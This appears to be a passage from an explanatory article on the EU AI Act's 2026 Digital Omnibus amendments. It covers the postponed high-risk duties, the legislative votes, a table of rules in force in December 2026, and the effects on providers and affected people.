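On 14 November 2025, Vanberghen wrote that rumours of a stop-the-clock were "baseless". Five days later the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* records the final approval on 29 June. The law delayed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products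 by a year, to 2 August 2028.

In Vanberghen's defence, the next sentence of the article says the rollout would continue "with flexibility as standards evolve", which is close to what the Commission later proposed. Under the Commission's plan, the high-risk duties would have begun a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council removed the link to standards and fixed the later dates. The timetable for the prohibitions and for the rules on general-purpose models also continued without a pause.

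But it was still wrong to call the rumours "baseless". They were about postponing duties because standards were late, and the Commission did propose that. There were also grounds for them at the time, since Agence Europe had reported both the Commission's denial of any pause and the possibility that its November package would reopen parts of the Act. Vanberghen's article mentions the coming package but still repeats the denial. A company that relied on the article would have kept preparing for August 2026.

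The Omnibus also introduced part of the lighter rulebook Vanberghen asked for in the article. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* explains that machinery makers now only have to follow their own sector's safety law, and that AI features that merely assist users or optimise performance no longer automatically make a product high-risk. The new rule on assistive features partly meets Ebers's objection because it ties the duties more closely to danger.

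Other parts of the law kept or added protections. Legislators banned AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual and intimate content. They also reinstated the requirement that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk class. Without registration, authorities would find it much harder to spot providers who wrongly exempt their systems.

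### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Start date | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original prohibitions | February 2025 | National authorities |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones | The Commission's AI Office |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | National authorities |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 | National authorities |
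| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

A panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel first met in person on 23 November.

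The Omnibus also clarified the AI Office's power to supervise AI systems when the same provider developed the underlying model. This could give a large developer one regulator for both its model and its chatbot. A start-up that builds on someone else's model still has to deal with national authorities, so the change does least for the small companies that have the most reason to worry about Meyers's criticism.

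The delay may matter to people affected by high-risk systems even after 2027. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to an identical tool launched a month later. Until the duties apply, an applicant rejected by such a tool has to rely mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law.
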